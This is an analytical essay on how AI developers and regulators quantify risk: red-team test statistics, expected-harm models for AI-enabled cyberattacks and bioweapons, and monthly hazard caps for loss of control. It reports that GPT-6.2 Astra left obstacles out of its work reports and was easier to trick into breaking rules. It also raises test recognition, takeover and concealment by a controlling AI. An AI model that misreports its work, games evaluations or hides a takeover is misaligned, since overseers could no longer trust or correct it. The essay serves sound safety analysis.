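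Withholding GPT-6.1 was a moderate step because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement between versions. That limited loss is a good reason to refuse a more dangerous version, but it does not show whether the earlier version was safe enough.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives stronger safeguards as the reason OpenAI scrapped the previous update. GPT-6.2 was at the Critical level for cyberattacks and was the first system OpenAI had released publicly at its High level for AI self-improvement. In one test, it turned recently disclosed browser flaws into working attacks in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions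 in response, although this made the system less useful for legitimate security work.

GPT-6.2 also had safety problems. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles when it reported its work, and in early tests it was easier to trick into breaking its rules. OpenAI adjusted its refusals and said it was investigating the omissions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubts that scoring about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests is reassuring. If newer systems are better at recognising tests and pose greater challenges, an unchanged score means that alignment is not keeping up.

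OpenAI rejected one version partly because of how it reported its work, but released GPT-6.2, which reported its work less completely than GPT-6 Astra did. The faults in GPT-6.2 may well have been much smaller than those in the rejected version. But without a published limit on such faults, outsiders cannot tell whether the system had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

### What the safety frameworks promise

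The same gap appears across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent.

All twelve frameworks scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of a harm. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Many frameworks also let the company decide whether to take major steps, such as pausing development.

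The assessors want companies to set a risk tolerance first and then choose safeguards that meet it. If a test shows that a system has a particular dangerous ability, the safeguards must reach a specified level of effectiveness, and the company must use a risk model to show why that level keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. A company that doesn't state a tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. An explicit figure would make it obvious if the company later accepted more risk.

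Most of the companies scored near zero on finding risks that nobody has identified yet. In a weighted scheme, this means they have no clear procedure for the residual weight.

The assessors who gave these scores work at SaferAI, which advocates stricter risk management, and they based their criteria on a scheme that some of them had helped to propose. They assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. A low score is therefore good evidence that a framework makes few firm commitments, but weaker evidence that the company is careless.

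### What a clean test result can show

Developers often support a release with tests in which nothing went wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result is worth. ("Red-team" tests are deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave.)

Suppose there are two hypotheses. If the system is unsafe, each test has a probability $p$ of a harmful result. If it is acceptable, the probability is lower, $rp$, where $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. After $n$ independent tests without a harmful result, the *evidence ratio* is

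$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n,$$

the probability of a clean result from an unsafe system, divided by its probability from an acceptable one. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after the tests.

Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of a needless delay, and $O$ the prior odds of danger. Release has the lower expected cost if the odds after the tests are at most $1/L$, so the developer should release only if

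$$\Lambda\le\frac{1}{L\,O}.$$

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, $\Lambda$ must be 0.01 or less to justify release. Kaur calculates that reaching this threshold takes 915 clean tests for a failure rate of 1 percent.

That figure depends on $r$, which Kaur sets at 0.5 because safety reports often claim to have halved a failure rate. An acceptable system then still fails in 0.5 percent of tests. If an acceptable system never failed, $r$ would be zero and about half as many tests would be enough:

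$$\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(0.99/0.995)}\approx914.1,\qquad\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.99}\approx458.2.$$

Rounding up gives 915 and 459. A clean result is weaker evidence in the first case because the two kinds of system behave more alike.

Under this assumption, a system that fails once in 200 tests has only about a 1 percent chance of passing 915 tests in a row. For an unsafe system, the chance is about one in 10,000. A clean result would therefore be strong evidence that the system is acceptable, but the developer would rarely see one even if it were. A more practical version of the rule allows some failures and requires about 139 extra tests for each. An acceptable system would then typically need around 3,000 tests and would fail about 15 of them.

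The prior odds are a pair of weights on two hazard models, and they can matter more than the tests. The table keeps $p$ at 1 percent and $r$ at 0.5.

| Cost ratio $L$ | Prior probability that the system is unsafe | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 915 |
| 100 | 10% | 478 |
| 100 | 1% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1,829 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 917 |

A developer who is 99 percent sure that a system is acceptable needs only two clean tests at the lower cost ratio. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the prior odds, and a company that wants to release a product has an incentive to choose odds that favor release.

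Rare failures require far more tests. With even odds and $L$ at 100, a failure rate of one in 10,000 requires 92,097 tests. If a developer can run only 100,000 tests, a clean result cannot halve the odds of danger if the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below that rate, developers should stop enlarging the test and look for other kinds of evidence. Seismologists face the same difficulty when they check a 10,000-year shaking level against 50 years of records.

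Real tests usually provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would, because many prompts are variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 915 prompts provide roughly as much evidence as 480 independent ones. The prompts may also differ from what people type after release. A clean result is evidence about behaviour in situations outside the test only if the developer has a reason to think those situations are similar to the tested ones.

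Better tests can reduce the number of tests required. Suppose a team of skilled attackers succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. Three independent campaigns without a success are then enough to reach an evidence ratio of 0.01. If the team also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable systems, twelve are needed. To learn these rates, a developer has to try the attack on systems already known to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur finds that companies almost never report such results. The calculation also assumes that the new system does not recognise the test, which is doubtful for Astra.

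OpenAI simulated 50,319 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, and found no misbehaviour at severity level 4. If the tasks were independent and the labels accurate, the true rate would be below about one in 16,800, with 95 percent confidence. Ten million similar tasks a day could still include almost 600 cases. OpenAI treats the simulation mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside users set different tasks.

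### The case for qualitative judgment

OpenAI has reasons to avoid a single figure. The Astra system card describes the test scores as a lower bound on ability, since better prompts or further training might bring out more. In a note added after the launch, OpenAI says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports a further explanation from 3 December that fixed tests cover only known problems, and that deliberate searches for bad behaviour do not show how often it happens in real use. OpenAI therefore combines both with monitoring of real use, and considers the combination more convincing than any one method.

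This is a good argument against turning a test score directly into a probability of catastrophe, but a weaker one against weights, since weighting is meant for cases where nobody knows which model is right. The people who approve a release must already believe that some scenarios are more likely than others. If they cannot defend a number, they could give a range or rank the scenarios, as the whaling committee does.

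Companies could also publish much of what Kaur asks for without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. This includes the number of independent tests, the number of failures, and the upper limit on the failure rate that these numbers imply. In nine public documents about advanced AI systems, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, but point out that it prevents outsiders from checking a decision. OpenAI could partly answer this objection by stating before its next tests how often a system may exceed its scope or misreport its work, and then applying the same limits to the version after the one tested.

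## AI misuse: estimating harm and setting a threshold

The thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic applied in 2026 describe what a system can do. A *risk threshold* instead limits the harm a release may cause, for example by capping the increase in the expected cost of cybercrime. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued for such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). For misuse, they recommended measuring expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. They wanted companies to use this estimate to decide how capable a system may be before it needs stronger safeguards, and then test for that capability. They advised against approving or rejecting a release on the estimate alone, because it is much less reliable than a test result.

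This requires a way to get from a test score to an amount of harm.

### Six steps from a test score to a loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, whose staff scored the companies' safety frameworks, propose a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its most detailed example is a criminal group that breaks into a small company, steals its data and encrypts the originals for ransom.

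1. The modellers choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. Their lists allow 560 combinations, of which they kept nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.
2. They break each scenario into parts. Expected annual harm is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. The chance of success is itself a product, because the group must get through every step, such as gaining access, running its code and spreading to other machines. A group with a 70 percent chance at each of seven steps succeeds about 8 percent of the time. If AI raised each chance to 80 percent, the group would succeed 21 percent of the time.
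3. They estimate every part for a world without useful AI, from incident reports and similar records, and ask an expert to review the result. To check that one reviewer was reading critically, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him. He objected to all three.
4. They choose tests that measure relevant abilities. The cyber report uses Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The modellers rank the tasks in each by difficulty.
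5. They ask experts to link the tests to the attack. A typical question is how likely a group would be to get through a step if it had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. With ten quantities and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. An estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two.
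6. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and calculates the annual loss. Many repetitions give a distribution of losses.

The last step already uses model weights. The computer picks each of the nine experts equally often, so each is in effect a hazard model with a weight of one ninth. The average loss can depend mostly on the one or two experts with the highest estimates, just as the plant's mean hazard depended on model C. In the ransomware results, three quarters of the simulated losses were below the experts' average.

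The calculation gives no residual weight to routes to harm that nobody has modelled. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that such calculations normally include a "leak" term for these routes, and that they set it to zero for simplicity.

### What the cyber models found

Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware against small companies, because the process takes weeks or months. For all nine scenarios, the modellers also had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented security experts.

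According to these simulated experts, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI attracting more attackers, and in others from AI making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

Both human and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm was sometimes more than ten times as high. If the simulated experts were similarly low elsewhere, the results for the other eight scenarios are also too low. One security expert checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values, but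 no human panel estimated those eight scenarios.

Expected harm went *down* in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues think that part of the decrease comes from the way these experts stated their uncertainty. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the method calculates an average from the lowest value $a$, the most likely value $m$ and the highest value $b$:

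$$\frac{a+4m+b}{6}.$$

Suppose the most likely damage from an attack without AI is \$2 million, with a range of \$1 million to \$15 million and an average of \$4 million. A simulated expert then raises the most likely damage to \$2.5 million but gives a narrower range of \$1.5 million to \$4 million. The average falls to about \$2.6 million, even though the expert believes AI makes a typical attack worse.

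Human experts made mistakes too. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty.

The link to test scores also goes out of date quickly. In October 2025, the best published score on Cybench was about 55 to 60 percent. By July 2026 it was about 93 percent, so the test could no longer distinguish the strongest systems from one another.

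### Thresholds from a Bayesian network

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticize many company thresholds for relying only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting them to harm. They want numerical thresholds with stated uncertainty, so people can tell when a system is approaching one. They propose calculating these thresholds with Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use.

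A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from causes to effects. Each fact has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. When evidence about one fact comes in, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the others.

Suppose a regulator allows at most a 10 percent chance that a new system will add more than \$1 billion a year to phishing losses. An analyst draws a network with two causes. There is a 40 percent chance that the system can run a convincing phishing campaign on its own, and an independent 50 percent chance that criminals can get around its safeguards. If both are true, the chance of such losses is 30 percent, and otherwise it is 2 percent. Both are true with probability 0.2, so the overall chance is

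$$0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.02=0.076,$$

and the system passes.

The company then runs a test that 90 percent of capable systems and 20 percent of other systems pass. The system passes, which raises the chance that it is capable from 40 to 75 percent and the chance of large losses to 12.5 percent. The regulator can now work backwards from the limit on harm to a requirement that someone can test. To get the chance of large losses below 10 percent, the company must show that criminals have less than a 38 percent chance of getting around the safeguards.

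Jackson and colleagues' case study is also about phishing. It covers AI's effects on how realistic and personal the messages are, how much of the work criminals can automate and how many messages they send. It also covers AI-based defences. The paper offers a method rather than a definite threshold.

The main attraction of a weighted hazard model is that analysts can add new evidence without starting again. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal with limited technical skills had used an AI agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November, the company had found a state-sponsored group that used AI for 80 to 90 percent of its tactical work. Reports like these should change an estimate of how many people can launch a serious attack.

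However, Bayes' rule can only revise the probabilities in the diagram that the analyst drew. Suppose a colleague thinks that email companies would respond with better filters, so that the chance of large losses when both causes are present is 10 percent instead of 30. Her network gives an overall chance of 5 percent, and the system passes. Both analysts can be consistent and still disagree, so the regulator needs a weight for each network. The system fails only if the first analyst's network has more than two thirds of the weight.

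### A common scale for different companies

Companies describe their thresholds in different words, which makes them hard to compare. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to translate them into expected harm. Their example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic system from April 2026. For each of ten kinds of cyberattack, they multiply the extra attempts that AI makes possible by the chance of success and the damage per success. For ransomware against large companies, the calculation is

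$$5{,}000\times0.6\times\$4\text{ million}=\$12\text{ billion a year}.$$

The ten kinds add up to \$67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the system. This total is then adjusted for stricter or looser forms of release. The range in the last column reflects only uncertainty about the worldwide cost of cybercrime.

| Release | Extra harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify it | \$135.8 billion | \$27–272 billion |
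| Public access | \$67.9 billion | \$14–136 billion |
| Public access with stronger filters | \$39.3 billion | \$8–79 billion |
| Vetted users only | \$0.32 billion | \$0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | below \$0.01 billion | |

The reference level for harm is \$1 billion, a figure from California law. To keep harm below that level, safeguards would have to cut misuse to about 1.5 percent of what public access would allow.

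The inputs vary greatly in quality.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cybercrime without AI | \$500 billion a year | An outside estimate, with a 90 percent range of \$100 billion to \$1 trillion |
| Success of attacks on large companies | 60 percent | Six successes in ten attempts by Mythos Preview on a simulated company network |
| Division of the cost among kinds of attack | \$12–100 billion each | The authors' guesses, adjusted to add up to \$500 billion |
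| Extra attempts because of AI | 2–20 percent | The authors' guesses |
| Misuse that gets past vetting | 0.1–9 percent of public access, depending on the attacker | The authors' guesses |

Even the 60 percent figure is an extrapolation, because success on a test network is not the same as success against a real company. The calculation also applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If the success rate of the 50,000 attempts that criminals already make against large companies each year also rose from 50 to 60 percent, that would add another \$20 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders, which would lower the total. About 73 percent of the total comes from common attacks such as phishing, where defenders are expected to gain most. Even if defenders cancelled all of that harm, public access would still cost about \$18 billion a year.

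Anterola and colleagues present every number as an illustration and make a strong claim only about public access. A system crosses their proposed threshold when it first completes the whole 32-step attack on the simulated network within a fixed computing budget, so the threshold does not depend on the dollar amounts. GPT-5.5 would also have crossed it, since it completed the attack in two of ten attempts.

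To keep a single lucky run from deciding the result, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This doesn't work with the type of interval it uses, because the lower end is above zero after even one success. A system that completes the attack only 5 percent of the time would have a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts. Requiring the lower end to be above a minimum rate, such as 10 percent, would make the interval useful, although someone would have to justify that number.

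The proposal includes no estimate of harm for automated AI research. The proposed threshold is progress five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months, measured on an index that combines many tests. Mythos Preview came to about 2.7 times the trend.

### Two estimates of one attack

The paper contains a second estimate of how often attacks on large companies succeed. The authors took the chance of success at each stage from the ransomware model of Murray and colleagues. Multiplying these chances gives 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the 60 percent from the simulated network. The authors use the higher figure and call the difference an open question.

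A weighted scheme would keep both success rates. One describes ransomware against a small company and the other the takeover of a large network, and neither clearly fits real attacks better. For public access, the weights don't affect the decision, because the harm is far above \$1 billion either way. They don't affect it for vetted access either under the authors' central guesses, because the harm is \$0.32 billion with the higher success rate and \$0.18 billion with the lower one, both below \$1 billion.

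The weights would matter if the other inputs were less favourable. Suppose cybercrime costs \$1 trillion a year and vetting lets through twice as much misuse as assumed. Vetted access then causes \$1.26 billion of harm with the higher success rate and \$0.71 billion with the lower one. The weighted mean exceeds \$1 billion if the higher rate has more than about 52 percent of the weight. A company should measure how well its vetting works before debating the weights, since the measurement would probably change the answer more.

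### The laboratory trial

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues could not produce a figure. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so there is no record from which to estimate how often people try or succeed. Some stages of an attack also require physical materials or practical skill, so a system that gives excellent written advice may not increase the overall chance of success by much.

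A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026) had 153 novices work in a wet laboratory, either with AI systems or without them. The success rate was 5.2 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without, which matches four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. A rough 95 percent interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.2 to 2.8.

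After seeing the data, the researchers also estimated that the success rate on a typical single task was 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be, but it uses more of the data.

The interval is consistent with very different hazard models. Suppose that, without AI, the chance that a novice kills more than 50 people with a biological weapon is $2\times10^{-4}$ a year, and that a regulator allows a release to add at most $1\times10^{-4}$ to that chance. Suppose also that AI multiplies the chance of a successful attack by the same factor as it multiplies the chance of success on one task.

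| Hazard model | Effect of AI | Hazard with AI | Increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low uplift | × 0.74 | $1.48\times10^{-4}$ | $-0.52\times10^{-4}$ | Pass |
| Middle uplift | × 1.4 | $2.80\times10^{-4}$ | $0.80\times10^{-4}$ | Pass |
| High uplift | × 2.62 | $5.24\times10^{-4}$ | $3.24\times10^{-4}$ | Fail |

All three are compatible with the trial, including the result for the complete task. (If the high factor applied separately at two stages, the total would be almost 7, which the overall result makes unlikely.)

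In this case we can get the weights from the data. If we treat the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 percent chance that AI's effect is above 1.5, the level at which the release fails. The weighted mean increase is about $0.95\times10^{-4}$, so the release just passes. But the release would fail if the hazard without AI were 10 percent higher, and nobody knows that hazard that precisely.

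The choice of statistic matters as much here as it does in a nuclear plant's earthquake design. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a future biological threshold might apply when the 90th percentile of AI's estimated effect is above a fixed level, such as 2. On the same reading of the trial, the mean effect is about 1.5 and the 90th percentile is about 2.1. The systems in the trial would cross that threshold, even though slightly fewer people succeeded with them than without. Anterola and colleagues would not apply their rule to this trial as it stands, because they want estimates for the hardest stages of an attack, such as obtaining materials and spreading the agent.

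These weights cover only the chance variation among 153 people, not the possibility that laboratory tasks are a poor guide to making a weapon or that a determined attacker would learn more than a volunteer. The trial also used AI systems from mid-2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. In Anthropic's own trials, which scored written protocols, Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, but Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that these trials were small and had no published intervals, and that a system that recognised the trial might have given less help. The trend is therefore unclear. Some weight should move towards the high-uplift model for newer systems, but no trial has measured how much.

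### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks signatories to define levels of risk for each serious danger and to justify the risk they accept. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the system has reached. Companies can define the levels by capability alone, but they must still estimate the probability and severity of harm. These estimates can be qualitative. Companies also commit to leaving a safety margin and to going ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The code covers cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

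California's SB 53 is more specific about the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce such risks. But the law sets no limit on how probable a catastrophe may be, and according to Anterola and colleagues, it penalises a company only for breaking its own framework.

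Neither text therefore contains a full acceptance criterion. Two companies could comply with both while accepting hazards a hundred times apart.

Using California's \$1 billion as a limit on expected annual harm also changes its meaning. Most of the \$67.9 billion in the Mythos Preview calculation comes from millions of small frauds and thefts. Only two of the ten kinds of attack cause more than \$1 billion of damage at a time, and the paper's guesses imply about 0.0026 extra attacks of those kinds a year, or one in roughly 380 years. The paper acknowledges this mismatch. A regulator who cares about single disasters needs the rate of these large attacks, but it comes from the least certain part of the calculation. The same inputs imply that, without AI, about seven attacks a year would each cause at least \$3 billion of damage, which seems far too many.

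### Are the numbers too precise?

One objection is that such figures look more exact than they are. A company could justify releasing its system because \$0.32 billion is below \$1 billion, even though the figure depends on a guess about vetting. People may also stop questioning a guess once a computer has simulated it many times. The modellers accept much of this. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they consider more useful for comparing risks and choosing which defences to improve.

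The modellers reply that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If two experts disagree about whether AI will "significantly" increase ransomware, they may not know what they disagree about. If they write down the number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage, they can see which figures differ. Numerical forecasts can also be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay the same, someone has to revise it, whereas a forecast of a "significant" increase is compatible with almost any outcome. The modellers add that aviation regulators already set numerical limits, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

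This is a convincing reason to publish the estimates. It is a weaker reason to base a release on them, because aviation has far more data, and a forecast about a rare biological attack may never be tested. A sensible compromise is to check how wrong the inputs would have to be to change the decision. The estimated harm from public access to Mythos Preview is 68 times the \$1 billion level, while the estimate for vetted access is about a third of that level. In the ransomware study, human and simulated experts differed by more than a factor of ten. A disagreement of that size would not change the result for public access but could easily change the one for vetted access. However, if three inputs were each four times too high, together they would use up nearly all of the margin for public access.

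## Loss of control: limits on monthly catastrophe hazard

Loss of control, in which AI systems permanently take power from humans, has never happened, so any figure for its hazard is a judgment, whereas estimates of misuse can start from the frauds and break-ins that criminals already commit. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026, would nevertheless have the US government directly limit the hazard of losing control. In its example, each company must keep its existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, below 1 percent a month.

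Several outside assessors would get the same access to a company that its employees have. Each would estimate the company's risk over a coming period, and the government would average these estimates, using the same weights for every company. The result is a weighted mean hazard with assessors in place of models.

The assessors would have to agree on what counts as losing control. They could choose a late sign, such as a billion deaths, but by then governments might no longer be able to intervene. An early sign, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre, would be more useful but vaguer and harder to agree on.

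### Where 1 percent comes from

A constant hazard of 1 percent a month leaves a 99 percent chance of getting through each month. The chance of a catastrophe within 18 months is therefore

$$1-0.99^{18}\approx16.5\%.$$

If the hazard changes from month to month, analysts add up the monthly figures to get the *cumulative hazard*, $H$. The probability of a catastrophe is then $1-e^{-H}$. Eighteen months at 0.01 give an $H$ of 0.18 and a probability of about 16.5 percent. The probability is close to $H$ when $H$ is small, but much lower when $H$ is large. For example, a 75 percent probability requires an $H$ of 1.39.

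The AI Futures Project derived its monthly figure from a total probability of takeover. It assumes that the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every mental task takes 18 months at full speed. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a risk cap that still keeps the United States ahead of China. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.95 percent per company per month when spread over three companies and 18 months.

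The calculation is sensitive to the length of development and the number of companies. If the cap stretched development to 30 months, the same total risk would allow each company only 0.57 percent a month. At 1 percent a month each, three companies together have a 42 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months, and five have a 60 percent chance. The project expects less danger early in the period than late, so it would set the actual monthly maximum above 1 percent.

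It also calls the 1 percent threshold "enormously high". The threshold is about 14,000 times the hourly limit that aviation regulators set for catastrophic failures, and the harm would be far worse. Even so, the project thinks companies may find it extremely difficult to stay under 1 percent while their systems are improving so fast.

The same proposals include simpler rules that a regulator can check more easily, such as a temporary pause, or minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. But a risk cap also rewards a company for becoming safer without slowing down, for instance by withdrawing a system it has caught misbehaving. The project considers a well-run cap its best option but lists serious ways it could go wrong. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use a judgment call to punish a company it dislikes. The outside risk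 review that the project cites as a precedent contains no numerical estimates.

### State hazard and step hazard

A monthly hazard figure can combine two kinds of danger. *State hazard* comes from using a system of a given ability, and it builds up for as long as the system runs. *Step hazard* comes from moving to a stronger system whose behaviour nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far the company advances. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes the distinction from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

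Suppose developing a much stronger system carries a total step hazard of 6 percent, spread evenly over the work, and running the company's systems adds a state hazard of 0.5 percent a month.

| Time taken | Step hazard | State hazard | Cumulative hazard | Hazard per month | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 3% | 9% | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| 15 months | 6% | 7.5% | 13.5% | 0.9% | 12.6% |

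The slower company meets a cap of 1 percent a month and the faster one breaks it, although the slower company is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The slower company spreads the same step hazard over more months and adds nine months of state hazard. Slowing down lowers the total hazard only if the company uses the extra time to make its systems safer. A monthly cap therefore works best alongside a limit on cumulative hazard. For example, to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 10 percent, the combined cumulative hazard of all the companies would have to stay below about 0.105.

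### Two assessors who disagree

Suppose two assessors examine a company. The optimist estimates a hazard of 0.1 percent a month and has a weight of 0.8. The pessimist estimates 5 percent and has a weight of 0.2. The weighted mean is

$$0.8\times0.1\%+0.2\times5\%=1.08\%,$$

so the company breaks the cap. The pessimist contributes 93 percent of the total. Even if the optimist lowered her estimate to zero, the mean would be exactly 1 percent, which is still not below the cap. If the pessimist came down from 5 to 4.5 percent, the company would pass. It therefore has a strong reason to spend its time arguing with the pessimist.

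The company could also wait. If the government revises the weights by Bayes' rule, as the duck managers do, each month without a catastrophe slightly raises the optimist's weight, because she gave such a month a probability of 99.9 percent and the pessimist gave it 95 percent.

| Months without a catastrophe | Pessimist's weight | Weighted mean hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.08% |
| 1 | 19.2% | 1.04% |
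| 2 | 18.4% | 1.004% |
| 3 | 17.7% | 0.97% |
| 12 | 12.0% | 0.69% |

The mean falls below the 1 percent cap after about 2.1 months, so the company passes. The mean started just above the cap, and a small shift in the weights was enough to bring it under, even though neither assessor has changed her mind and the company has not made anything safer. The pessimist still has a weight of more than 18 percent, and if she is right, the company has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over 18 months.

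The update also assumes a constant hazard. In the scenario that Gan builds from the AI Futures Project's figures, the hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed one. At 1.2 a month, a catastrophe would happen after about 25 days on average.) On these figures, there is about an 85 percent chance that the first 12 months pass without a catastrophe, followed by a 71 percent chance of one in the last six. A quiet first year is therefore likely even on a very dangerous path. It is evidence about that year's systems, but the assessors need to know about the stronger ones that come next.

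Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom's point about colliders applies here too, since any panel that meets to revise the weights will find no catastrophe on record, whichever assessor is right. Someone could conclude that the record should not change the weights, which would leave the mean at 1.08 percent. In the table, survival instead counts as ordinary evidence, because it was less likely if the pessimist is right.

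This difficulty is smaller for harms that leave witnesses. If an AI system stopped a company from switching off its own data centre, people would probably survive to report it, so the absence of such reports is more informative than the absence of extinction. Such an event could still have gone unreported, because a system that had taken control might hide it.

### A ceiling and a deadline

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on hazard and a deadline for development. The deadline matters because a country that slows down too much may lose its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so in Gan's scenario each level of capability can arrive no more than 12 months late.

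In the model, a company divides its growing supply of computing power among customers, research that makes its systems more capable, and safety research. If $F$ is capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\dot F$ is the speed at which it rises, the hazard is

$$\lambda=\big[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\big]\,e^{-S}.$$

Here $h(F)$ is the state hazard and $k(F)$ is the step hazard per unit of capability, both without protection. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time $S$ grows by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the hazard halves.

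The answer depends on how much a month of safety research reduces later hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan derives a value from the AI Futures Project's judgments. He treats the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a one-year pause at the start, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce that fall. Under this assumption, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He calls this value the *fitted productivity*.

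He then works out the least productivity that could keep both promises.

1. Without protection, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. The scenario's ceiling is 0.0492 for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Safety knowledge must therefore reduce the hazard by a factor of 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings.
2. If the company put all its computing power into safety research at the fitted productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months. It would need at least 17.2 months.
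3. Development can last at most 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay. Since 17.2 divided by 30 is 0.57, safety research must be at least 57 percent as productive as the fitted value.

Below 57 percent, no rule can satisfy both guarantees. Even at 57 percent it may be impossible, because the calculation allots no computing power to making systems more capable.

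Gan therefore also looks for a policy that works. The company spends the first 12 months only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can repeat its original research with 12.5 percent of its supply instead of 50 percent. It puts the rest into safety. Under this policy, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan does not know whether any policy would work.

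| Policy | Productivity (fitted value = 1) | Catastrophe risk | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | none |
| 12 months of safety research, then delayed development | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same | 1 | 2% | 13% |
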